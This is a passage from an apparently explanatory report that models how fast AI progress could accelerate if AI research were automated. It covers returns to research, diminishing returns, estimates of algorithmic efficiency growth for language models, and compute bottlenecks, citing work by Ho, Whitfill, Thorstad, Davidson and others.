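| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last (λ = 1) | Ten doublings (λ = 1) | Ten doublings (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 D | 47 D |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 20.6 D | 13.1 D |
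| 1 | 1 | 10 D | 10 D |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 D | 8.2 D |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 D | 5.9 D |

Raising r from 0.83 to 1.2 makes ten doublings about three times as fast when λ is 1, but only 1.6 times as fast when λ is 0.4. A low λ means that researchers duplicate a lot of each other's work, so a growing workforce adds less and progress stays closer to exponential on both sides of r = 1. It is then hard to tell for quite a long time whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1.

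When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If r is 1.2 and λ is 1, the doublings add up to 9.2 D. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite, and treats the result as a sign that the equation must stop applying before then. One reason it would stop applying is that building each new AI system takes some minimum time. The equation could still be accurate over a large range of improvement before that.

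### The length of the first doubling

The table gives times only as multiples of D, and an experience curve can't supply D because progress at the start depends on θ and c as well as on λ and β. Making θ ten times as large makes every doubling ten times as fast without changing r. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, similarly finds in a different model that a higher baseline rate of research speeds up progress without affecting whether progress reinforces itself.

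With λ equal to 1, ten doublings take:

| First doubling | r = 0.83 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 months | 3 months |
| 1 month | 1.7 years | 6 months |
| 7.6 months | 13 years | 4 years |

The last row uses the current rate of threefold a year, at which efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. D matters more than r here. If the first doubling takes a month, progress that keeps slowing still reaches a thousandfold gain sooner than accelerating progress that starts at today's rate.

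The same gap affects published forecasts. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill derived from three subfields of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else held up research. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

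Estimating the time in years requires assuming a starting pace as well as a value of r. Suppose "pace" means the growth rate of efficiency, λ is 1, and efficiency takes time D to double first. A tenfold rise in pace then takes 8.3 D if r is 1.2 and 3.2 D if r is 1.9. For that rise to take 1.5 years, the first doubling would have to take about two months if r is 1.2 and about five and a half months if r is 1.9. If the first doubling took 7.6 months, the tenfold rise would take about five years at the lower r and two years at the higher.

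Full automation would probably shorten the first doubling, because it could increase research effort suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs similar to today's, the computing power of one leading company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If effort rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.4, progress would become about 16 times as fast, and the first doubling would take two weeks instead of 7.6 months. Ten doublings would then take a little over six months even at an r of 0.83.

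With a λ of 1, the first doubling would take five and a half hours, which isn't believable. A thousandfold jump is far outside the data used to estimate λ, and the calculation assumes that experiments and training runs never delay the researchers. The calculation is useful mainly for showing the limits of what r can bound. If the initial jump is large, most of the speed comes from the jump, and r only determines how long that speed lasts.

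Writers also disagree on what counts as an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A process with an r of 0.83 and a first doubling of two weeks would meet only the second definition, but it would still leave society little time to react.

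### When effort grows more slowly than efficiency

The threshold at an r of 1 depends on effort rising in proportion to efficiency. Suppose instead that a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by γ%, so that E = cA^γ. The growth rate then depends on A^(γλ−β), and progress accelerates only if

r > 1/γ

γ could be below 1 if humans still do part of the work. If research effort is a weighted product of human and AI labour, with a weight of 0.8 on AI, then γ is 0.8 and r must exceed 1.25. Some of the potential gain can also fail to reach the next system. Burtsev includes a factor for the share that survives testing, review and integration, and losing a fifth of the gain would have the same effect. But γ could be above 1 if the discoveries that make AI researchers cheaper to run also make each one better at research.

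Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume a γ of about 1 in *Rebooting the Singularity*, their defence of the idea that AI could improve very rapidly. A reader objected that two copies of one AI system lack the different training and ideas that two human researchers bring. One author replied with a thought experiment in which a company can duplicate Ava, a talented engineer. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and come up with new ones, whereas a company that hires ordinary engineers has to accept less talented people as it expands. The reader thought this might work for a few copies, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

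λ already accounts for duplicated work, but estimates of r come from human researchers and so include their λ. If AI copies duplicated each other's work so much that λ were half the human value, with β unchanged, r would also halve, and an estimate of 1.4 would become 0.7. Progress would then slow with AI researchers, even though the human record implied acceleration.

### Do diminishing returns prevent an explosion?

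In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that improvements to AI would probably become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved in the US for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they got fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

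Thorstad accepts that AI systems could avoid one cause of the decline in research productivity, the difficulty of mastering a growing body of knowledge. But he thinks running out of easy discoveries "is a feature of problems, not agents", so new kinds of researchers can't prevent it. Even a small decline would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

The premise is well supported. β is positive in every case where researchers have measured it, and nothing in those cases suggests that AI research would be an exception. But the conclusion follows only if β is larger than λ, because the number of AI researchers compounds over the same cycles.

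With an r of 1.2 and a λ of 1, progress per unit of research effort falls by a factor of about 320 after ten doublings of efficiency, the kind of decline Thorstad describes. But research effort grows by a factor of 1,024, so the growth rate rises to 3.2 times its initial value. With an r of 0.83, progress per unit of effort falls by a factor of about 4,200 over the same ten doublings, and the growth rate drops to a quarter of its initial value. Research productivity falls sharply in both cases, but growth speeds up only if research effort grows by a larger factor than productivity falls.

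Chips, one of Thorstad's main examples, count against the argument on this test. Research productivity fell 18-fold while transistor density rose about three-million-fold. If research effort had risen in proportion to density, it would have far more than offset the fall. The figures for drugs and crops are inconclusive on their own because they don't show how much the technology improved while productivity fell.

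Thorstad says in a footnote that diminishing research productivity concerns what a fixed research input achieves, not how much input AI systems would supply. That is correct, but the supply of input determines whether AI progress speeds up.

A better version of the argument is that β rises as a field matures. Thorstad makes a related point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that smarter machines would be proportionately better at designing machines. Chalmers gave the example of Alan Turing, whose small advantage over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Forecasts that assume a constant r have the same problem, because they apply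 estimates from past levels of efficiency to much higher ones.

Burtsev models what happens if research gets harder as it approaches a limit. He calculates a "reproduction number", similar to the one used for diseases, by dividing the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. For the Jones equation with full automation, this number equals r. In his reference case, research gets harder in proportion to 1/(1 − x), where x is how far AI has come towards the limit of the current approach. If the number starts at 3 and the strength of the feedback doesn't change, it falls to 1.5 halfway to the limit and to 1 at two-thirds of the way, so progress would accelerate for a while and then slow down. Nobody knows where such a limit lies for AI, and a new approach could move it.

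Thorstad is more persuasive about extreme forecasts. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. If intelligence followed the equation for efficiency with a λ of 1, those figures would require an r of about 4.5, more than twice the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

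He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. This is a good reason not to equate a thousandfold gain in efficiency with a thousandfold gain in intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the feedback loop, which only requires a more efficient system to do more research with the same chips.

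Thorstad disputes a demanding hypothesis, that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond partly by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The calculations with different values of D support this reply because they show that progress can be dangerously fast without accelerating. Diminishing returns alone don't rule out a fast takeoff, because they don't necessarily keep r below 1, and progress could still be fast if they did.

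### Several weak loops together

The calculations so far hold computing power fixed and let only software improve. AI systems could also do research on chips and earn money to pay for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how these effects combine. In the model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output finances further research. Growth accelerates if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

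A simplified version shows how that can happen even when each loop is too weak by itself. The amount of AI labour is the product of three things: how efficiently the software runs, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how many dollars companies spend on chips. If AI labour grows by 1%, each of the three eventually grows by some fraction of a percent in response. Growth rates of multiplied quantities add, so AI labour then grows by the sum of the three responses. If that sum is above 1%, the process accelerates.

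For research, the response is r multiplied by the weight of AI labour in the research. Suppose that AI systems do all software research with an r of 0.7, but have a weight of only 5% in chip research. The r of 5.2 for chips, which measures transistor density, stands in here for computing power per dollar:

| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7 × 100% | 0.70 |
| Chips | 5.2 × 5% | 0.26 |
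| Spending | 1% more AI labour leads to 0.08% more spending | 0.08 |
| Total | | 1.04 |

Only the software loop comes close to 1 by itself, and removing any one of the loops brings the total below 1. A bound based on the r of software alone would wrongly rule out acceleration. The chip loop contributes a lot despite little automation because the returns to chip research have been so high. The result is also fragile, because if those returns were 2.2, the lowest of the values from Nintil's data, the chip loop would contribute 0.11 instead of 0.26 and the total would be 0.89.

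The loops also work at different speeds. A company can use better software almost immediately, but Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. In this example, software progress would probably slow at first, as it would with an r of 0.7 alone, and accelerate only once the new chips arrived. An early slowdown would therefore be weak evidence that the whole process was fading.

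Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, their model reached a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. A single loop with an r of 1.2, a λ of 1 and a first doubling of 7.6 months would take about as long, 5.8 years. They also found that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. That is a substantial condition, and Chan and colleagues, who cite this finding, say researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

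Feedback loops can also combine across companies. Suppose an improvement at either of two AI companies leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at its rival, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company's own feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration, but the further improvements at both companies add up to 1.1 times the original. Burtsev proves the general result for any number of companies or countries.

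A value of r estimated from one company's research and progress could therefore be too low, because it leaves out the benefit that rivals get from the company's discoveries, or too high, because it includes progress that came from others' ideas. Estimates for a whole field, such as the one for computer vision, largely avoid this problem because they compare all the field's researchers with all its progress.

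## How fast AI training efficiency has risen and what it tracks

To estimate r for language models, we need to know how fast their algorithmic efficiency has grown. Central estimates range from about 3 to 10 times a year, but the error ranges are so wide that r could be well below 1 or well above 2. Some of the measured gain also came from larger training runs and better data, so more research alone might not produce the same gain.

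### What computation leaves unexplained

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from each model's performance, training compute, and release date, because they cannot observe it directly.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the training computation needed to match the winning image-recognition network of 2012 fell 44-fold by 2019, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

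Language models are harder to compare because each benchmark is useful for only a year or two before models reach the top scores. One method is to pick a level of capability and plot how much computation successive models used to reach it, but few models share a level, so the estimated rate can be badly wrong. In an example from Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computation. Repeating that gain every month would give an implausible improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

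Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, which is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

C = k · ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training computation, k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a company had trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and their average k was 0.168. Subtracting k · ln F from each model's capability leaves b, which rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

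exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Efficiency here is a residual, like total factor productivity for an economy, so it includes any error in the other terms. The estimate is sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 implies that efficiency grows by a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 implies a factor of 20. Including the statistical error within each family, the range is 1 to 50.

### Estimates from 3 to 10 times a year

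The most widely used figure comes from 2024, when Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from language models released between 2012 and 2023 that efficiency tripled each year. Their original 95% interval for the doubling time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to growth of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with newer data widens that range to 1.5 to 64 times a year.

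Parker Whitfill found a more basic problem with this estimate. The 2024 model assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any date. But the companies with the most computing power probably also had the best algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Ho accepts that correcting for this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Range |
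|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, first stage of training | 3 times | 1.5–64 (95%, recalculated) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, mostly the first stage | 6 times | 1–50 (across model families) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Language models, all training | 10 times | 2–50 (80%) |

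The last row is Ho's personal judgement, which he says could change from day to day. It is higher partly because it includes post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason through problems and follow instructions. Companies publish too little about the computation used in post-training for anyone to measure a trend.

Ho still thinks efficiency has probably risen several-fold each year, because different methods produce estimates of roughly that size. A direct comparison also supports this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge with the same amount of training computation, which implies that efficiency rose by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. But if companies train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, estimates based on those benchmarks will overstate progress.

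### An old invention that gains value with scale

If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the algorithms and data of 2025 would be about a million times as efficient as those of 2019. Language models from those years don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the source of the gains.

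Researchers took a very small modern language model, with 3.6 million parameters, and replaced its newer components with older ones to measure how much more computation it needed. Most of the changes mattered little. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies, raised efficiency by 17%, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate raised it by less than 5%. The largest gains were just under twofold. The gains overlapped. Tested separately, four of the changes appeared to raise efficiency by a combined factor of 3.4, but reversing all four at once increased the computation needed by a factor of only 1.3.

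A 2024 estimate implied that AI training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Together, the changes examined improved it less than tenfold, and others known from the literature added less than another tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM with the Transformer at different training scales. The LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time, was the standard design until the Transformer began to replace it in 2017. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16.

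Extending the fitted curves to 2 × 10^23 operations, the assumed frontier in 2025, gives a total gain of 21,400 times over the LSTM. Counted in doublings, 91% of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more training text. Both changes matter more at larger scales. For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives a gain of 6,930 times, or 2.23 times a year.

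This is a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, about a millionth of what frontier training runs use. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs for large training runs, so better settings could narrow the gap with transformers.

But if the result holds even roughly, one invention can look like continuing innovation. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as T^s, where T is training computation. If T grows at a continuous rate g, efficiency measured against the LSTM grows at a rate of s · g, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a company that kept training the same modern design, with computation growing along its historical trend of 4.2 times a year, would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency, which corresponds to an s of about a third. Measured against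 an ordinary Transformer, the company would show no gain.

### If training computation stops growing

Scale-dependent gains matter for the feedback loop because people calculating r usually attribute the whole rise in efficiency to research. Suppose measured efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. If a 63% gain each year came from using the Transformer at larger scales, efficiency would otherwise rise 1.84-fold a year and r would be 0.56. These figures cover different periods and are only illustrative, but the correction could be large enough to change whether r implies that AI progress speeds up.

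Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms raise capability here only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T², and automated researchers would have to wait for more computing power. This limit is separate from any shortage of computing power for experiments.

One good reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because computing power was growing and companies wanted such methods. Another is that if computing power stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that work well at a fixed scale, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

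The other reply, in Davidson's (2026) *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concerns measurement. Davidson agrees that scale-dependence weakens the case for an explosion, but thinks the effect is small if AI companies measure their progress every few months. A company that compares this quarter's method with last quarter's, at the scale it now uses, counts the switch from LSTMs to Transformers only once and leaves out any later growth in the Transformer's lead over LSTMs, which are no longer in use. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, though, and asks them to publish the data.

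The switch also can't explain much of the sixfold estimate for recent models, because nearly all of them are Transformers. Newer methods may also have benefits that depend on scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found little sign of this in the later changes they tested.

### Better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Epoch AI considers his argument the best case for that view. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages, while companies now filter the text heavily, generate some of it with other models and tailor it to the tasks they care about. They also spend a lot on training data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

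Training on another model's output can save a lot of computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model, so the apparent gain of more than thirtyfold overstates the total saving. This kind of saving is less useful at the frontier, because a company trying to build the first model at a new level of capability has no stronger model whose output it can train on.

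Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the claim. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public text collection. They trained models on combinations of the two and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, the newer data raised efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold.

If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year, and data accounts for about two-thirds of the doublings. This rate is well below the central estimates for language models, perhaps because the experiment was small and used only public methods and data. It also left out post-training, where companies now spend heavily on data.

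Patel and Han's finding is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han could not have detected the switch to Transformers because it came before 2019. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data. They do cite a study in which one carefully filtered dataset was ten times as efficient as older ones, though most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

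If data explains much of the progress, counts of researchers leave out many of the people responsible, including the contractors who write and grade examples. If the number of contractors grew faster than the number of researchers, r is lower than the usual estimates. Dependence on data could make future progress either slower or faster. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, whereas AI systems might be able to produce post-training data in large quantities.

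### Recent models and a possible break in the trend

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a kind of data that AI companies rarely share, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss has fallen over time, but Kaplan notes that it doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning later in training.

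*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that people often overestimate how much computation goes into Anthropic's models.

Such overestimates bias the residual. If analysts think a model used 3 × 10^26 operations when it used 10^26, its efficiency is three times as high as they calculate. The same proportional error every year wouldn't affect the estimated growth rate, but if the error has grown, published estimates of efficiency growth are too low. However, the 10^26 figure is for a single training run and excludes the experiments behind it.

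These models also count against the view that scaling up old inventions produced most of the gains. Epoch AI had already noted that capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason.

Progress may also have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. This loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. We can't tell how much of this came from better algorithms without knowing how much computation was used for each model.

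Ho and colleagues found an earlier, less certain break in the trend. The capability of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time. Estimates of r that divide one growth rate by another assume steady growth, and neither finding gives that assumption much support.

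### Several curves fit the same record

Staff, chips and training computation all grew exponentially while efficiency did. By Sahal's identity, efficiency would then follow a power law in any of them, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues collect the rates for the inputs:

| Measure of experience | Growth per year | Exponent if efficiency triples each year | Exponent if it rises tenfold |
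|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2–3 times | 1.0–1.6 | 2.1–3.3 |
| AI chips | 3.3 times | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Computation per training run | 4–5 times | 0.7–0.8 | 1.4–1.7 |

A curve based only on time would fit as well as these three. The choice of curve matters once an input's growth rate changes. Suppose training computation grew by a factor of 2 each year instead of 4.5, while the number of staff kept growing as before. Efficiency would still triple each year if it depends on time or staff, but would grow by a factor of only 1.7 if it depends on training computation.

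Prices have the same problem. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites an informal analysis in which the cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months from November 2021, a roughly tenfold fall each year. This is a trend over time, which is what the generalised Moore's law describes.

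Converting the price trend to Wright's law requires choosing a measure of output. If the number of AI chips doubles every seven months while the price halves every 3.6 months, the exponent is 7/3.6, or about 1.9, and the learning rate is 74%. If we instead counted the text that models have produced, and the total grew tenfold a year, the learning rate would be 50%. The 74% rate is far above the 44% for transistors, but it doesn't show that making more chips caused the price to fall, because the price also depends on better software, cheaper hardware and the profit margins of AI companies.

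### Returns to research for language models

Eth and Davidson, who use the same definition of r, argue that it is probably above 1. Their main evidence is the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, and they report that preliminary work at Epoch AI found a value at least as high for language models.

Ho and Whitfill later published two estimates for language models. One measured research effort by counting papers on both language processing and deep learning. Its central value was higher than the one for computer vision, and its whole 90% interval was above 1.

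The other used the growth of OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computation grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. Ho and Whitfill gave computation a weight of 0.67, their estimate of its share of research spending. With efficiency growing at 1.1 a year, the threefold rate from 2024,

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So whether r is above or below 1 can depend on whether effort is measured by papers or by company inputs. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that Transformers took from computer vision. OpenAI's inputs leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than the company. Including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

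Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. With effort tripling, the uncertainty about efficiency alone gives a wide range:

| Growth in efficiency per year | r |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 |
| 3 times | 1.0 |
| 6 times | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 2.1 |
| 50 times | 3.6 |

Replacing the 2024 estimate with Ho's current best guess roughly doubles r. But Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence, because the gains that depend on larger training runs are evidence against one.

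This range is much too wide to bound the speed of AI progress. More years of the same data would narrow it only if the inputs stopped growing together.

Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments. Researchers could vary data and algorithms one at a time to separate their effects, as Patel and Han have since done at a small scale. A company could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare their discoveries to see how much progress depends on computing power. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Testing this at the scale of today's leading models would take enough computing power to train one, which few organisations have.

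## Inputs that more research labour cannot replace

Almost every estimate of r comes from a period when researchers, their equipment and their computing power all grew together. Automation could multiply only the labour. Progress might then be limited by experiments, by tasks that only people can do, by how well the work can be divided, or by the time needed to train the next model. Nobody has measured these limits well, but rough calculations suggest that they would restrict the first jump in speed far more than an experience curve does.

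### When only labour multiplies

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, work out what happens if research labour grows and computation doesn't. Suppose research effort is a weighted product of experimental compute, K, and labour, L, with the weights they used for OpenAI:

E = K^0.67 · L^0.33

Ten times as much of both inputs gives ten times the effort, but ten times the labour alone gives only 2.1 times. The returns to extra labour are therefore a third of r. The central estimates of r for three fields of AI fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, so AI progress would slow down after full automation.

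In a weighted product, enough labour can still make up for any shortage of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. For the weighted product, σ is exactly 1.

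The extreme case is a σ of zero. Imagine a laboratory with 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week, where each experiment takes one researcher a week. Another 900 researchers would add nothing. For less extreme cases, economists usually use this formula, here with equal weights on the two inputs:

E = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Starting with one unit of each input and holding compute fixed, research effort rises by these factors:

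| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, however much labour is added. This ceiling is hard to detect in advance. With ten times the labour, a σ of 0.83 gives nearly the same effort as a σ of 1, so it would be difficult to distinguish the two values using data from a period of modest change.

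### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They first worked out when AI software could improve explosively after AI systems replace human researchers, with all hardware fixed. In the terms of the Jones equation:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, r above 1.
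- If σ is 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour must be above 1. With a weight of a third, r would have to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion by themselves.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in all. For each company and year, they compared the amount of research computation per employee with the price of labour relative to computation. If companies minimise costs, then

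ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of computation. The slope of the fitted line, σ, was 2.58. Computation had become much cheaper relative to labour, and companies had bought far more of it per employee, as we would expect if the two are good substitutes.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It replaces K with research compute divided by training compute, which is roughly the number of such experiments a company can run. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for the laboratory where extra researchers add nothing. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing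 share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead.

The choice between the two versions matters far more than the statistical error in either. Whitfill and Wu note that adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were right. But the second version relies on worse data. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computation they spent on research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year.

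The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in the data, so any change in computation per employee that the size of training runs doesn't explain must come from headcount. The estimate of −0.10 shows only that, for a given size of training run, headcount hardly responded to relative prices. It doesn't show what happens when experiments become scarce, because the data include no period when they did.

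The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. With equal weights, that value would cap research effort at roughly 300 times its starting level.

Computation became abundant relative to labour in these years, whereas automation would make labour abundant relative to computation. Even perfect records from the period would show only how companies used more chips when researchers were expensive, not whether they could use more researchers when chips are scarce.

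### Better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that researchers need experiments rather than computation as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. They can also run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then rise in proportion to A:

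E = F(AK, AL) = A · F(K, L)

The second step holds because doubling both inputs in the standard formula doubles effort. Neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, so σ no longer matters, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1. The full value of r applies here, without the reduction to a third.

The reply works only if experiments at a fixed capability remain informative. If researchers need experiments close to the frontier, the gain disappears, because better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable. A company whose research compute is a third of its training compute has enough for a third of a frontier-sized run both before and after the improvement. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at much larger scales, but they can already extrapolate some results from very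 small models.

Forethought's best evidence comes from the past decade, when the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. The lack of a slowdown counts against the most pessimistic estimate of σ, though the measured progress includes gains that came from training at larger scales. However, Josephson reports evidence in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and validate.

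Companies can also get more from their experiments by choosing them well. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares how AI systems and human experts choose experiments, finds that models' efficiency with experimental compute has recently doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Better researchers could therefore get more from a fixed stock of chips, even if adding many mediocre ones might not help. Estimates of σ based on headcounts don't account for this difference in researcher quality.

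Estimates of σ from other industries are of limited help. According to Forethought, they imply that unlimited labour would speed up AI progress by a factor of between 2 and 100. An estimate of about 0.7 for US manufacturing implies a factor of about 6. Forethought thinks any factor below 10 is implausible because abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. It also notes that the industrial studies mostly cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, over periods too short for factories to reorganise much.

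These are good reasons to distrust the industrial figures, but Forethought's replacement for them is mostly judgement. It chooses a σ between 0.83 and 1, under which compute would matter little at first and a great deal later. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

### Tasks that only people can do

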